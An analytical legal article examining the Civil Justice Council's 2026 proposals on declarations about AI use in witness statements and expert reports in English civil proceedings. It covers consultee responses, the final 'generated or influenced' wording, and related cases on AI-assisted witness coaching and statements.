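The Bar Council, APIL and Birmingham Law Society (*Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI*, 2026) answered the questions on witness statements in April 2026. They agreed that a trial statement should contain the witness's own evidence, but disagreed on how to protect it.

| Type of statement | February proposal | Bar Council | APIL | Birmingham Law Society |
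|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not for trial | Lawyer's or firm's name, no declaration | Any declaration should apply here too | Agreed with the proposal | Broadly agreed with the proposal |
| For trial, under PD 57AC | Declaration that AI did not generate the content | Agreed | Answered "Not applicable" | Agreed in substance |
| For trial, in other cases | The same declaration | Agreed | Wanted guidance instead | Agreed in substance |

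The Bar Council connected its support for the trial declaration to the rule against leading questions. It argued that most of the relevant AI tools enhance text and suggest what to write, so using them is inconsistent with the purpose of a trial statement. A solicitor who asks the site manager, "The bags were soaked, weren't they?" is suggesting the word to him. A program that replaces "wet" with "soaked" does much the same, and he may be less likely to object to the word when it appears in a finished paragraph.

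The Bar Council saw no "principled justification" for requiring the declaration only for trial witness statements. It worried that a statement might not be in the witness's own words, or might contain factual claims the witness would not have made unprompted. Either could happen in a statement for any kind of hearing.

The working group did little to defend its distinction beyond calling it "a real one" and comparing non-trial statements to pleadings. Another argument for it is that lawyers themselves make some of these statements, often to explain what has happened in the case so far, and it hardly matters who or what chose the words. Birmingham Law Society gave neutral summaries of procedural history as an example of harmless AI use, and thought a general duty to disclose such uses would probably be disproportionate.

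Other non-trial statements matter a great deal. An injunction application may depend on what a company director says he saw, and the judge will usually decide it on the documents, without cross-examination, so his evidence is tested less than it would be at trial. For contested evidence of this kind, the Bar Council's argument is stronger.

The Bar Council proposed prohibiting AI in any part of a non-trial statement that deals with "a disputed or potentially disputed issue of fact". This follows the risk more closely than a rule based on the type of hearing, but lawyers would have to predict what their opponents might dispute, sometimes before those opponents had responded to the claim. The Bar Council also said that any declaration should apply to all witness statements. That would be simpler, but a solicitor's statement explaining why she missed a deadline would then need a declaration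 about AI.

### Declaration or guidance

APIL accepted the distinction between trial and non-trial statements, and thought professional standards were enough for non-trial statements. It opposed the declaration for trial statements, although it agreed with the proposal's premise that these should always be in the witness's own words and that AI should do no more than basic tasks such as correcting spelling or grammar. It also accepted that AI could "essentially redraft a claimant's entire words".

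Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements "would reduce efficiency"* presented APIL's objection as mainly about efficiency and innovation, and quoted APIL's president, Matthew Tuff, who called a declaration "overkill". But Tuff was describing a declaration that a lawyer *had* used AI, whereas the Council's proposal for trial statements was a declaration that AI had *not* generated the content. APIL's written response makes the points about efficiency and innovation in its introduction and its answer on pleadings, but its answer on trial statements relies on a different argument.

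APIL pointed out that AI may have generated some of the documents a witness uses, and feared challenges if someone then detected the use of AI in the statement. Suppose a warehouse worker injures her back, and a manager uses a chatbot to produce the employer's accident report, which says she "attempted to lift the load unassisted". She reads the report before she speaks to her solicitor, and the phrase ends up in her statement. Even though the solicitor has not used AI, the employer's lawyers could argue that AI had generated part of the statement's content and that the declaration was false.

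The February wording did not clearly exclude this. The group was evidently thinking of AI used to draft the statement, but the declaration concerned the origin of its "content", and the phrase came from a chatbot. In the Business and Property Courts, the list of documents the witness had consulted would help to show where the phrase came from. APIL answered "Not applicable" on PD 57AC, which suggests that its members' cases generally fall outside that practice direction, so their clients could not count on such a list.

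APIL had therefore found a real defect, but the group could have corrected it with a sentence about documents that existed before the statement. The defect is a weaker reason for having no declaration at all, because guidance would have to deal with the same question. APIL recognised this when it asked for guidance to "clarify the position" on AI-generated documents. It also wanted the guidance to repeat the own-words principle and remind witnesses that AI could change the meaning and tone of what they said.

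That last suggestion has an advantage over the group's proposal because it is directed at witnesses. A lawyer's declaration would not have stopped the site manager from consulting a chatbot at home, but a clear warning might have. But nobody has to sign guidance, and a solicitor in a hurry may never read it.

Birmingham Law Society, which had opposed a general declaration for pleadings and skeleton arguments, thought tighter control was "most justified" for witness statements. In its view, the case for restricting AI grows stronger the closer a document is to the witness's personal recollection. Besides fabrication, it was concerned that AI might subtly change the emphasis, confidence, chronology, level of detail or tone of the evidence, which could affect the fairness of the proceedings even if nobody intended it.

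The committee nevertheless wanted the declaration reworded to concentrate on substantive generation or alteration, and to allow spelling and grammar correction that does not affect meaning. This would have dealt with much of the difficulty over "rephrasing", although someone would still have had to judge whether the meaning had changed. The committee also asked the group not to cast doubt on ordinary drafting help from lawyers. In answer to the consultation's general questions, it suggested that rules should depend on whether a tool "generates, alters or materially influences substantive content", which is close to the final report's test of whether AI has "generated or influenced" the content.

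The Law Society's position is less clear. Carey reported that it supported declarations of non-use in some circumstances, and trial witness statements would be an obvious candidate. But because it preferred gradual change, it might still have objected to an early amendment of Part 32.

### The July update

In its summer statement, the working group described "a high degree of alignment across respondents" on pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents, according to Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026). It reported "different views" on whether witness statements needed further safeguards or disclosure requirements. Neither that article nor Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI* gives the number of respondents on each side, but the division is consistent with the disagreement between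 APIL and the two bodies that supported the declaration.

The group said that responses had consistently stressed the authenticity and integrity of the witness's evidence, and the importance of personal recollection. Consultees had said that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" in ways that might not be immediately obvious. But the group thought that many of these concerns overlapped with existing principles on preparing and testing evidence, and were not new problems created by AI. It wanted to consider whether statements of truth, disclosure obligations and cross-examination were already sufficient.

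This was a retreat from February, when the group had proposed specific wording for a declaration. Local Government Lawyer reported that the group was now exploring whether it could find a "proportionate and workable approach", and whether any form of disclosure would help the administration of justice or complicate it. For expert evidence, by contrast, the group already supported "proportionate transparency". The law firm Weightmans, which had itself responded to the consultation, told insurers that the question was particularly relevant to casualty, motor, liability and fraud claims, where witness evidence often helps to decide who is liable and for how much.

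The existing safeguards are weaker against AI rewriting than the group's question might suggest. A witness who signs a statement of truth confirms that they believe the facts are true, and someone who makes a false statement in a document verified this way can face proceedings for contempt of court. That is a serious deterrent to lying, but the site manager who signed "shortly after 2 pm" was not lying. He accepted a confidently worded sentence because it matched his memory well enough. A statement of truth does not require him to confirm that he would have put it that way himself.

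The supplier's lawyers would probably not see the solicitor's interview notes or instructions to the program, which could reveal how the sentence came about. The notes would still contain the words "gone two I think", but legal privilege often allows a party to withhold documents that its lawyers create to prepare for litigation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's 2020 draft appendix to PD 57AC expressly preserved any privilege in documents generated to obtain evidence.

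That leaves cross-examination, in which a good advocate might ask the manager how he knew the time, and he might then say that he was not certain. This works best when the advocate has some reason to be suspicious. It can happen only if the manager gives evidence at a hearing, so a party deciding whether to settle before then has only the polished version of his statement.

A criminal case that Legal Futures reported alongside the update shows when cross-examination is likely to be enough. During a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court, it emerged that the only prosecution witness had used AI to prepare for the hearing. The witness's phone contained a summary of what they recalled, followed by cross-examination-style questions and suggested answers. The judge regarded this as impermissible coaching and halted the prosecution.

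The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered the trial to be relisted. It considered that the trial process could deal with any unfairness to the defendant in this case. The jury could see all the AI material, whereas witness coaching normally happens in private. The witness had also given their main evidence in a recorded interview long before using AI, so the jury only had to assess the answers in cross-examination against those the AI had suggested. The court still said that all witnesses "should be firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare to give evidence. It referred to the CJC's consultation and suggested that the police, prosecutors and the committee responsible for criminal procedure rules might want to consider the subject too.

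Civil witness statements usually lack both of the features that reassured the court. The opposing party may not know that AI was used, and the statement is the main evidence, so there may be no earlier recording to compare it with. A declaration would not supply a recording, but it would make the solicitor consider whether AI had changed the evidence at a stage when she still had her notes and could restore a phrase such as "I think".

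## The final declaration for witnesses of fact

In October 2026 the working group recommended a declaration after all, but one made by the witness instead of the lawyer. Witnesses of fact, who give evidence of what they know or remember, would declare that they had not prepared their statement with an AI tool that had "generated or influenced its substantive content", according to Legal Futures. February's list of forbidden changes, from "altering" to "rephrasing", does not appear in any of the three press accounts of the final report. Witnesses who have only had their spelling corrected should be able to make the new declaration, but it may be harder for someone who read an AI summary of the emails before seeing a solicitor.

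### The witness signs

In February, the Civil Justice Council proposed that the "relevant legal professional" make the declaration, at least outside the Business and Property Courts. Carolino, Local Government Lawyer and Legal Futures all report that the witness would make the new one. None mentions a matching certificate from the lawyer, and there probably isn't one, because Carolino reports that the group opposed all AI declarations except those for witnesses of fact and experts. Lawyers in the Business and Property Courts would presumably still certify that a trial statement complies with PD 57AC, while those in other courts would still sign nothing about how they had prepared the evidence.

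The witness is better placed than the solicitor to say whether AI was used at home. The site manager who took delivery of the wet bags would know if a chatbot had written up his memories before he met his solicitor, but she might not.

But solicitors usually prepare witness statements, and a witness who receives a typed draft by email cannot tell what software was used on it. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe a criminal case, *R v Jerome Gibson*, in which a police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". (Such a statement describes the effects of a crime, and the judge considers it when sentencing.) The officer quoted the sentencing guideline and told Copilot to aim for the highest sentence and a text "to make a judge or reader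 weep". The result drew on what the victim had said in the interview. A victim who knew nothing of those instructions could have honestly signed the October declaration even though it would have been false.

If a solicitor did the same in a civil case, the February version would have required the declaration from her, the right person to make it. Under the October version, the witness signs the declaration, and the court would have to rely on the solicitor's duty not to mislead it. She could not properly file a declaration she knew was untrue because of her own use of AI, so she would have to tell the witness what she had used before asking for a signature. The practice direction could usefully require this.

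### A result instead of a use

The February declaration would have stated that nobody had used AI "for the purposes of generating" the statement's content. The October declaration would instead state that any use of AI did not have a certain result. Legal Futures reported that the working group stressed its focus was on "the result of such use, not on the use itself", nor on the tool. Carolino adds that the declaration would not stop anyone from using a particular tool.

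The two tests can give different results when a program does more than its user wanted. Suppose the site manager asks for a spelling check, and the program also changes "some of the bags were wet" to "the bags were wet". Under the February version, his solicitor might have argued that nobody had used AI for the purpose of generating content, although the word "altering" in the February list would have weakened her argument. Under October's version, his purpose is irrelevant, and he cannot truthfully sign because the program has changed what he says about how many bags were wet.

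The February proposal and the October declaration also lead to different results when a program achieves less than its user wanted. The manager might ask a chatbot to rewrite the whole statement, dislike the result and go back to his own draft. He has then used AI for the purpose that the February proposal was meant to rule out, but he can make the October declaration if nothing from the chatbot's version remains in the statement.

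The new test does not interfere with people when AI has done no harm. It should also last longer, because a rule about results does not need rewriting whenever a word processor gains a new feature. Its disadvantage is that people have to work out what effect a program had, whereas they generally remember what they asked it to do.

### Which statements need it

The declaration proposed in February applied only to trial statements. All three press accounts of the final report describe the new one as applying to witnesses of fact, and none limits it to trials. If that is the full recommendation, a company director whose statement supports an application for an injunction would make the same declaration as a witness at trial. The accounts are short, however, and could easily have omitted such a limit.

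The wider coverage matches the Bar Council's request in April that any declaration should apply to all witness statements. None of the three accounts attributes the change to the Bar Council.

Legal Futures reports an exemption for statements that legal representatives prepare and sign themselves, unless they give them as witnesses of fact. So the group seems to have replaced a distinction between hearings with one between witnesses. The new distinction works well for a solicitor who sets out the steps in a case so far, because that account doesn't need to be in her own words. It also works for a solicitor who was in the room when two companies agreed a price and later has to give evidence of what they said, because she is then a witness of fact like anybody else there.

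A solicitor's statement asking the court to excuse her missed deadline is harder to classify. She writes as the party's lawyer, but she also describes from memory what she did and why, and the other side may not believe her. This is evidence of fact in the usual sense of the term, so the declaration would again be required for a routine kind of statement that the group had wanted to exempt. The press accounts do not make clear whether the declaration applies here.

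They also do not settle whether the declaration would apply to litigants in person. The February proposal covered only statements that a lawyer had helped to prepare. Witnesses would now make the declaration themselves, so they could do it without a lawyer, and someone who gives evidence in their own case is plainly a witness of fact. But the review excluded litigants in person, and the group may have meant to leave them out until the separate work it recommended was done.

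### The group's reasons

The working group, quoted by Legal Futures, said the declaration was "to secure the integrity of the witness's evidence" and to make sure that witnesses gave it in their own words.

Both reasons echo the July update, which, as Legal Futures reported, had already described consultees' fear that AI might "influence" evidence. Birmingham Law Society had come even closer with its proposed test, which covered a tool that "materially influences substantive content".

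The wording resembles Birmingham's, but there is little evidence that the group took it from there. The group had already used "substantive content" in February, to separate administrative uses from the rest. Legal Futures attributes the call for guidance on litigants in person to the consultation responses, but gives only the group's own reasons for the witness declaration. The passage Carolino quotes from Sir Colin Birss's foreword singles out no respondent. The responses probably influenced the choice of words, and the final report may say so, but the published accounts of it do not.

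In July the group also wondered whether statements of truth, disclosure and cross-examination were already enough. It must have decided they were not, since it recommended something more. None of the press accounts explains how it reached that decision.

### Is "influenced" wider than the February list?

Every verb in February's list describes a program altering or diluting what the witness has already said. The October wording is much wider in that "influenced" also covers a program's effect on the witness beforehand, for example when it supplies a detail that the witness later repeats to a solicitor in good faith.

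The final declaration is narrower in one respect. A lawyer could not have signed the February version if AI had rephrased the evidence at all, even without changing its meaning. The October version concerns "substantive content", so on an ordinary reading a lawyer could sign it if AI had changed the wording of the evidence but not its substance.

That reading is hard to reconcile with the group's reason. If the purpose is to have evidence in the witness's own words, a chatbot's paraphrase defeats it, however faithful. One answer is that the existing rules already require the witness's own words, so the declaration need only deal with substance. Another is that word choice is part of the substance, because a judge may draw conclusions from it. For example, a judge would probably form different impressions of a witness who said the bags were "a bit damp" and one who said they "exhibited moisture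 ingress", even though both might be reporting the same thing.

On balance, the October declaration is the wider of the two, because the uses of AI it newly covers can affect what a witness believes happened, while those it may newly permit mostly concern style.

The declaration, as the press reported it, also has no threshold for how much AI influence counts. Birmingham's test applied to AI that "materially" influences content. Suppose the site manager remembers the date of the delivery but not the day of the week. He looks it up, reads "Tuesday" in an AI-generated answer at the top of the search results, and puts that in his statement. Read literally, the declaration prevents him from signing, because an AI tool has influenced the content. No sensible judge would object, but he has to decide whether to sign before a judge can consider the question.

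### One statement under both wordings

The site manager originally told his solicitor, "It turned up late, gone two I think, and some of the bags were wet." The table shows how five uses of AI would affect his statement for trial, assuming Legal Futures reports the October wording accurately.

| Use of AI | Could the lawyer have signed in February? | Could the witness sign in October? |
|---|---|---|
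| Software transcribes the interview | Yes | Yes, if no error changes the evidence |
| A program corrects his grammar | Doubtful | Yes, if the meaning is the same |
| He reads an AI summary of emails before the interview | Probably | Uncertain |
| A chatbot rephrases a paragraph | No | Uncertain if the meaning is the same, otherwise no |
| A chatbot suggests what he might recall | Yes, if she did not know | No, if he adopts a suggestion |

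Transcription was the clearest exception in February, and it remains safe in October as long as the transcript is accurate. But software that leaves out "um" might also leave out "I think", and the manager might not notice when he reads the statement through. The statement would then omit his doubt about the time, though nobody intended that. The solicitor used AI only to transcribe, which would satisfy a test based on purpose, but the declaration would be wrong under a test based on results.

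There is some evidence that this is a practical risk. In *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Hilborne (2026) reported concern that social workers' use of such tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents". Social work records are not witness statements, and the tools may differ, but a solicitor who records an interview would be wise to keep the audio.

The final declaration handles grammar corrections better than the February proposal did. If the manager says "them bags was wet" and a program writes "those bags were wet", the substance is the same and he can sign the declaration. The February paper was inconsistent on whether such corrections were acceptable, although Reed Smith read the proposal as exempting grammar checks.

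The email summary is the hardest of the five. Suppose the manager exchanged 40 emails with the supplier and has a chatbot summarise them before the interview. The summary gives the delivery time as 2.10 pm. In the interview he says "about ten past two", and he believes it. The solicitor could probably have signed the February declaration, because nobody had used AI to generate the statement, although APIL feared challenges over documents of this kind.

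Under the October wording, as reported, the answer depends on two unsettled questions: whether reading the summary was part of preparing the statement, and where the influence came from. If an email gave the time as 2.10, the manager could say that the email had influenced him and the chatbot had only passed it on. That argument fails if the chatbot made a mistake and 2.10 was when the lorry left the depot. The manager would then be offering a false detail from an AI tool as his own memory, so he would do better to read the emails.

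When a chatbot rephrases a paragraph of a witness's statement, it may keep the substance but not his "own words". If it has changed "gone two I think" to "shortly after 2 pm", the witness cannot sign the declaration, because his doubt has been removed. If it has kept his doubt and changed only the style, signing seems consistent with the text of the declaration but not with the reason behind it. Until a practice direction settles the question, a careful solicitor would restore the witness's wording from her notes.

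Finally, the manager might ask a chatbot what a witness in his position would usually remember. It suggests that he think about whether the tarpaulin was torn, and he now recalls that it was. If the solicitor first heard about the tarpaulin in the interview, he could honestly have signed the February version of the declaration. He could not sign the October version, because without the chatbot the tarpaulin would not be in the statement. This result is harsh if the tarpaulin really was torn and the question only reminded the manager of it, but it is easier to justify because neither he nor anyone else can now be sure that this is what happened.

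For experts, the group recommended a declaration that discloses AI's influence on a report, but the press accounts describe no such option for witnesses of fact who cannot sign theirs. The solicitor can replace a rephrased paragraph, but she cannot restore the manager's memory to what it was before he read about the tarpaulin. Presumably he would have to explain what had happened and let the judge decide how much weight to give his evidence.

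### Doubts that a declaration cannot remove

A High Court judge in Leeds had to decide a similar question in April 2026. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* quotes his judgment in *Godwin v Godwin*, a dispute over what should happen to a body after death. Neither side had a lawyer. An earlier order had required the witness statements to comply with PD 57AC and warned that the court might exclude those that did not or give them less weight.

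The defendant and his former wife disclosed in their statements that a "digital assistant" had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. It turned out to be ChatGPT. They claimed that each had written a first draft and uploaded it, and that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

Judge Klein was not satisfied, because both witnesses seemed to him sophisticated people who could have used the spelling and grammar checker in Word. He also found "digital assistant" an odd name for ChatGPT, and could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase or that the defendant had chosen it to obscure what he had done. Nobody had given him the first drafts, and he could not be sure that the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so he approached their evidence cautiously.

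By their own accounts, both witnesses could have made the October declaration, but it would have been of little use to the judge because he already had their assurance that ChatGPT had changed nothing of substance. He needed the drafts to compare with the finished statements. Press coverage of the final report mentions no duty to keep drafts or interview records. A witness who wants to show that a tool corrected only grammar would do well to keep the original draft.

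The case also suggests a reason for requiring a declaration. These witnesses attracted suspicion partly because they volunteered that they had used AI. Others who used it without saying so might have attracted none. If every witness of fact had to make the declaration, those who would otherwise say nothing would at least have to either admit AI's influence or deny it in writing.

The Doughty Street article expresses growing doubt that technology or human judgment can reliably show whether, and to what extent, AI was used in a legal document, so a false denial might go undetected. It also expresses doubt that courts and parties can realistically identify prohibited use without an admission, an audit trail or an obvious sign. The article still says witness evidence should be the witness's own, but raises concern about disproportionate side disputes over procedure.

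October's wording makes a breach harder to prove. Under February's, an opponent who found the manager's chatbot history might have been able to prove one from the prompts alone, by showing that he had asked for a rewrite. Now the opponent would also have to show that the rewrite affected the substance. As Reed Smith said of *Godwin*, a court may be unable to separate substantive from cosmetic help afterwards. An opponent who finds only a spelling check, however, has no grounds for complaint. The new wording might therefore produce fewer disputes than February's, but those that remain could be more difficult.

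Many witnesses who made a false declaration would do so by honest mistake. A witness may not realise that the answer at the top of a search page came from AI, just as the barrister in *Ayinde* said she might not have. Others may think that "influenced" means "wrote". Such a mistake should not expose a witness to punishment for contempt, which requires that the person had no honest belief in what they said. But it could still embarrass them in cross-examination and lead the judge to trust their side less.

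### Rehearsing with a chatbot

The halted rape trial at Lewes Crown Court shows that AI can affect a witness and that this might easily have gone unnoticed. According to the Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026), decided on 4 June, the defence had challenged the complainant in cross-examination about where they had been at a particular time. The complainant went home, searched their cloud storage and produced screenshots for court the next day. The defence then asked for a full download of the phone, and the trial stopped for some days while this was done.

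According to its introduction, the AI material on the phone would show the complainant "how strong and consistent your account actually is". It included 24 practice questions, under headings such as consent and physical evidence. The court did not know what prompts the complainant had used. The defence did not accept that AI had written the documents, since a real person might have sent them, but the appeal went ahead on the basis that it had.

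The defence argued that cross-examination could not separate the complainant's own evidence from somebody else's. The trial judge agreed. In the Court of Appeal, the prosecution did not dispute that this was forbidden coaching, but argued that the judge had other remedies, such as adjourning, starting again with a new jury, or recalling the complainant for questions about the documents.

Lady Justice May and her colleagues sided with the prosecution, treating a halt to proceedings as an exceptional last resort. They mentioned the recorded interview, which apparently predated the AI material by years, and texts the complainant had sent to friends at the time. But they also said that coaching was not permitted "by any means", and that a court might have to consider excluding evidence in an extreme case.

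The ban on coaching applies in civil cases too, as Simmons & Simmons' *Court warns of witness coaching by AI* (2026) points out. Witnesses may still learn how a trial works, which lawyers call familiarisation. The site manager could ask a chatbot who speaks first in court, but he could not ask it for good answers about the wet bags.

The October declaration would do little about the kind of rehearsal in *FGD*, because civil witnesses sign their statements before trial, often months before. If the manager signs in March and rehearses with a chatbot in September, he breaks the rule against coaching, but his March declaration remains true. The judge will still hear his rehearsed answers in cross-examination.

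If he had rehearsed before making the statement, the declaration would matter much more, because the rehearsal could then affect his main evidence. He would have to admit the rehearsal or hide it, assuming he realised it had influenced him.

That assumption may be too generous. In *FGD* the judges quoted a warning about coaching from a 2005 decision, *R v Momodou*, that witnesses may come "even unconsciously" to see what their evidence needs, and that an honest witness may change the emphasis of his evidence to fit what seems a better-remembered version. The manager is a poor judge of whether a chatbot influenced him, but he knows whether he used one. He could more accurately answer a question about use, such as whether he had discussed his evidence with an AI tool before signing, and a judge could then decide what effect it had. The working group's preference for results over uses rules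 out that question, although it is probably the one a solicitor should ask at the first meeting.

Some law firms were recommending something like this before the final report. Reed Smith advised lawyers to set out at the start of every case which AI tools witnesses may use, and for what. Dechert suggested routinely giving early warnings about AI. A warning in the first letter to a client might prevent more harm than a declaration several months later, after the chatbot has made its suggestions.

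### What lawyers said about "influenced"

After the group published its wording, lawyers complained that the scope of "influencing" was unclear. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reported their concern that this uncertainty could complicate the safeguards, which might cover even routine preparation and research.

The complaint is fair. In a large commercial case, a solicitor may use AI to search thousands of emails and pick out the 20 she wants to ask a witness about. Those emails determine much of what the statement covers, so AI has in a sense influenced its content, even if the witness answers every question from memory and in his own words. He has to sign even though he may not know that she used AI.

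The group's explanation that it cares about results does not address this point, because the effect on the statement is itself a result. Its stated reasons help more. If the purpose is to protect the integrity of the evidence and the witness's own words, a search that only helps a lawyer choose her questions should not count, while a summary that tells the witness what happened probably should. That line is reasonable, but witnesses would have to infer it from the report's reasoning, and few will read the report.

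Sir Geoffrey Vos's defence of "targeted safeguards where they are needed", which Local Government Lawyer quoted, does not resolve the difficulty, because he was speaking about the report as a whole. Nor does the judge's instruction, which So reported on 9 November, because it was for experts.

The Civil Procedure Rule Committee could resolve much of this when it drafts the new practice direction, which the group wants to include guidance on preparing witness statements. Adding "materially" before "influenced" would resolve the manager's case. The committee would also need to say whether a witness can sign the declaration after reading an AI summary, and what should happen if a witness cannot truthfully make it.

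## Expert reports: from listing AI use to disclosing its influence

A witness of fact cannot truthfully make the October declaration if AI has influenced their statement, but an expert whose report AI has influenced can explain how and still submit it. The working group accepted from the start that expert reports might properly contain AI-generated material. In February it wanted experts to explain every use of AI beyond administrative tasks and to name their tools. In October it recommended a declaration only where AI had generated or influenced the substance of the report. Its deputy chair has since said that experts might have to name the tool only in exceptional cases.

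### An opinion that others can test

The site manager can tell the court that the bags of cement were wet, but whether the cement would still have set is a question for an expert, who may give opinions as well as facts. The court wants the manager's own words because his memory is the evidence. It is mainly interested in an expert's reasoning, which often rests on work done by others, such as laboratory test results or published research. AI output can be another such input. The Civil Justice Council thought an expert's evidence "may properly include AI generated material", provided the expert identified and explained it.

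Experts' duties come from Part 35 of the CPR and its practice direction, PD 35. Their duty to the court overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. The Academy of Experts, a professional body, summarises the other main duties in its guidance on AI, *Guidance for Expert Witnesses* (2026). An expert's evidence must be their independent product, uninfluenced by the pressures of litigation. They must give objective opinions within their expertise and consider facts that might detract from those opinions. They must also say when a question is outside their field, or when they have too little information to reach a definite view.

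Experts sign a statement of truth, prescribed by paragraph 3.3 of PD 35, in which they vouch for the facts within their own knowledge and for their opinions. Kennedys' *AI and the expectations for expert witnesses* pointed out that Part 35 has no specific guidance for experts on AI.

In most cases the other side's expert reads the report, so a mistake has a fair chance of being found. That check is lost when both sides share a single joint expert, which is common. Hilborne (2026), in *Groundbreaking research finds 31,000 expert witnesses working in UK*, reported on research for the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), another professional body, in which over 60% of respondents said they act as single joint experts, though only half of those had had training. The largest group of experts, 40% of the total, were medical practitioners, whose reasoning a judge is unlikely to be able to check alone.

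### The February proposal

The group proposed amending paragraph 3.3 so that experts would also have to explain how they had used AI, other than for administrative tasks such as transcription, and identify the tools. In the wording of the consultation questions, experts would sign a statement of truth confirming that the report "identifies and explains any AI which has been used".

The Civil Justice Council gave two reasons for disclosure. Undisclosed use of AI could put erroneous evidence before the court, and it could undermine "the level playing field between experts". The Council did not elaborate on the second reason, but it could apply, for example, when two accountants value the same business and both use AI to analyse the invoices. Without a rule, an accountant who volunteers this would be at a disadvantage, because she could spend an hour of cross-examination defending the software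 while the other, who didn't mention it, faces no questions about it.

However, the proposal went further than the group's reasoning supported. Just before making it, the group said it was difficult to see why experts should necessarily disclose using AI as a research tool or to extract material from voluminous documents. But neither use is on the group's list of administrative uses, so experts would probably have had to explain both.

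### A survey and an American case

The group relied on Bond Solon's *expert witness survey 2025* (2025) for evidence that experts were using AI. The training company ran the survey online with the Law Society Gazette in September 2025. Of the 525 experts who took part, 20% had used AI in their role as expert witnesses.

Most of these experts had used AI to help with research, according to Kennedys' *AI*. Others had used it to rephrase their writing, check grammar and spelling, or calculate results from data. The Law Society Gazette quoted one expert who used ChatGPT Plus as "a debating board", to challenge their own opinions and come up with ideas, but not to create content.

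The 20% figure is a modest basis for a rule because it counts people who used AI to check their spelling together with people who used it to calculate their results. It was also more than a year old when the final report came out. Bond Solon planned to release its 2026 survey on 6 November, according to Solicitors Journal's *High Court judge to speak on AI* (2026), a week too late for the group to use.

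In the 2025 survey, 14% of experts said they would accept an instruction from a solicitor who insisted on giving them a draft report generated by AI. Solicitor News' *High Court warns experts after solicitor insisted on using AI drafted report* says that Mr Justice Waksman, the judge in charge of the Technology and Construction Court, called such insistence a "gross breach of duty" by the solicitor. Disclosure would not cure that breach, because a report that a solicitor had a chatbot write is not the expert's independent work.

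The survey also found that 89% of respondents wanted specific guidance on AI. According to Kennedys, the survey report attributed the relatively low use of AI to a fear of "inviting unintended criticism". If that is right, a clear rule might make experts more willing to use AI and more open about it.

The group also took its one example of harm from the survey report. In *Kohls v Ellison*, a federal court challenge to a Minnesota law against election deepfakes, the state's expert witness on misinformation used generative AI to help draft his evidence and unwittingly cited academic articles that did not exist. The judge excluded his evidence in January 2025.

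The Civil Justice Council used the case to show that failing to disclose AI use could lead to erroneous evidence. But the immediate fault was that the expert had not checked his references. The other side might have checked them sooner if he had disclosed his use of AI, but it found the false ones anyway. Disclosure would be more useful where the references are genuine but the program has made a mistake in the analysis, because a lawyer cannot find such a mistake by searching a library catalogue.

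### The Bar Council's four objections

The Bar Council was less sure about experts than about witnesses of fact. In April it broadly agreed that further guidance on AI in expert reports was necessary, but expected barristers to disagree about the details. It gave four reasons why some barristers thought changing the statement of truth would not help and might be counterproductive.

The first was that the change would confuse the purpose of the statement, which is to confirm that experts stand behind their views and the material and calculations they used. An expert might identify the AI, think that was enough, and not verify its output. The Bar Council quoted the *Kohls* judge's concern about experts giving up their "independent judgment and critical thinking skills" in favour of ready-made answers. An expert can indeed disclose AI use and still breach the duty to be independent. But adding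 a sentence about AI would not excuse experts from vouching for their opinions in the same statement.

The second objection was that experts probably have to disclose much of this already. They must declare the facts and assumptions on which their opinion is based, including any facts gathered by AI. If AI summarised the evidence or drew conclusions from it, the expert has had assistance from others. On this view, the ordinary rules on evidence and procedure should cover AI use. The argument depends on treating a program like an assistant, which not every expert would think to do. PD 35 requires experts to say who carried out any test or measurement they relied on, and an engineer could reasonably take "who" to mean only people.

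The third objection concerned the wording, which would have to be broad enough for every field from surgery to accountancy. The February proposal did not specify how much detail experts should give. Some would write only that "AI has been used in the preparation of this document", a sentence barristers already see in some reports. Others might be reluctant to sign because they could not tell whether a feature of their search engine counted as AI. Opposing lawyers could also waste time cross-examining an expert who had not declared using AI as a thesaurus. This is the most persuasive of the four objections, because a standard sentence on every report would give the court almost no information, and the most conscientious experts would have the most trouble complying.

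Finally, the barristers wanted guidance on when to declare AI use, either for particular disciplines, such as medical evidence in injury claims, or as a general note or practice direction. The guidance could cover common uses such as generating chronologies and references or collating facts from many documents, and the CJC could then see whether anything more was needed. The barristers pointed out that a court struggles to verify the details of an expert's report, particularly a single joint expert's. That is a good reason for a declaration as well as guidance.

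Although the Bar Council relayed these doubts about a declaration by experts, it wanted any such declaration to be quite detailed. In answer to a later question, it said that wherever the rules required an endorsement about AI, except perhaps on skeleton arguments, the document should name the tool, because nobody could otherwise assess its reliability accurately.

### Support from APIL, and what the expert bodies advised

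APIL had opposed declarations by lawyers and declarations about witness statements, but it supported declarations by experts because lawyers usually cannot check an expert's work. It asked for guidance on what counted as substantial generative use, so that experts would declare it consistently. It also said that claimants should not suffer because someone else had failed to declare AI use. That is a real danger in injury cases, where the claimant may have little other medical evidence if the judge discounts the surgeon's report.

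APIL saw a benefit in naming tools because it would allow people to judge their quality. But it foresaw difficulties when an expert's firm had developed a tool in-house, when a tool was not publicly available, or when a contract restricted the disclosure of commercially sensitive information.

APIL argued that the proposal was in line with the Academy of Experts' guidance, published on 30 January 2026, less than three weeks before the consultation opened. According to APIL, the Academy advises experts to state clearly in the report whether they have used AI. But the guidance tells experts to "consider disclosing" their use, to check whether their duties or any court rules require it, and to discuss it with the lawyers who instructed them. The February proposal would have made disclosure an obligation instead of leaving it to the expert's judgment.

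In other respects the Academy of Experts asks for more than the working group did. It sorts uses of AI into low-risk, high-risk and prohibited. Summarising documents is normally low-risk, unless it amounts to material analysis on which the opinion will be based. Generating the opinion is high-risk. Experts should tell the instructing lawyers about any high-risk use beforehand and make sure that nobody objects. They should also keep a record of their prompts and be prepared to disclose it in the proceedings. A table of examples at the end is stricter, and rates using AI to draft substantive analysis or opinion as an "extreme" risk. Having AI write the whole report is prohibited, even if the expert edits it afterwards.

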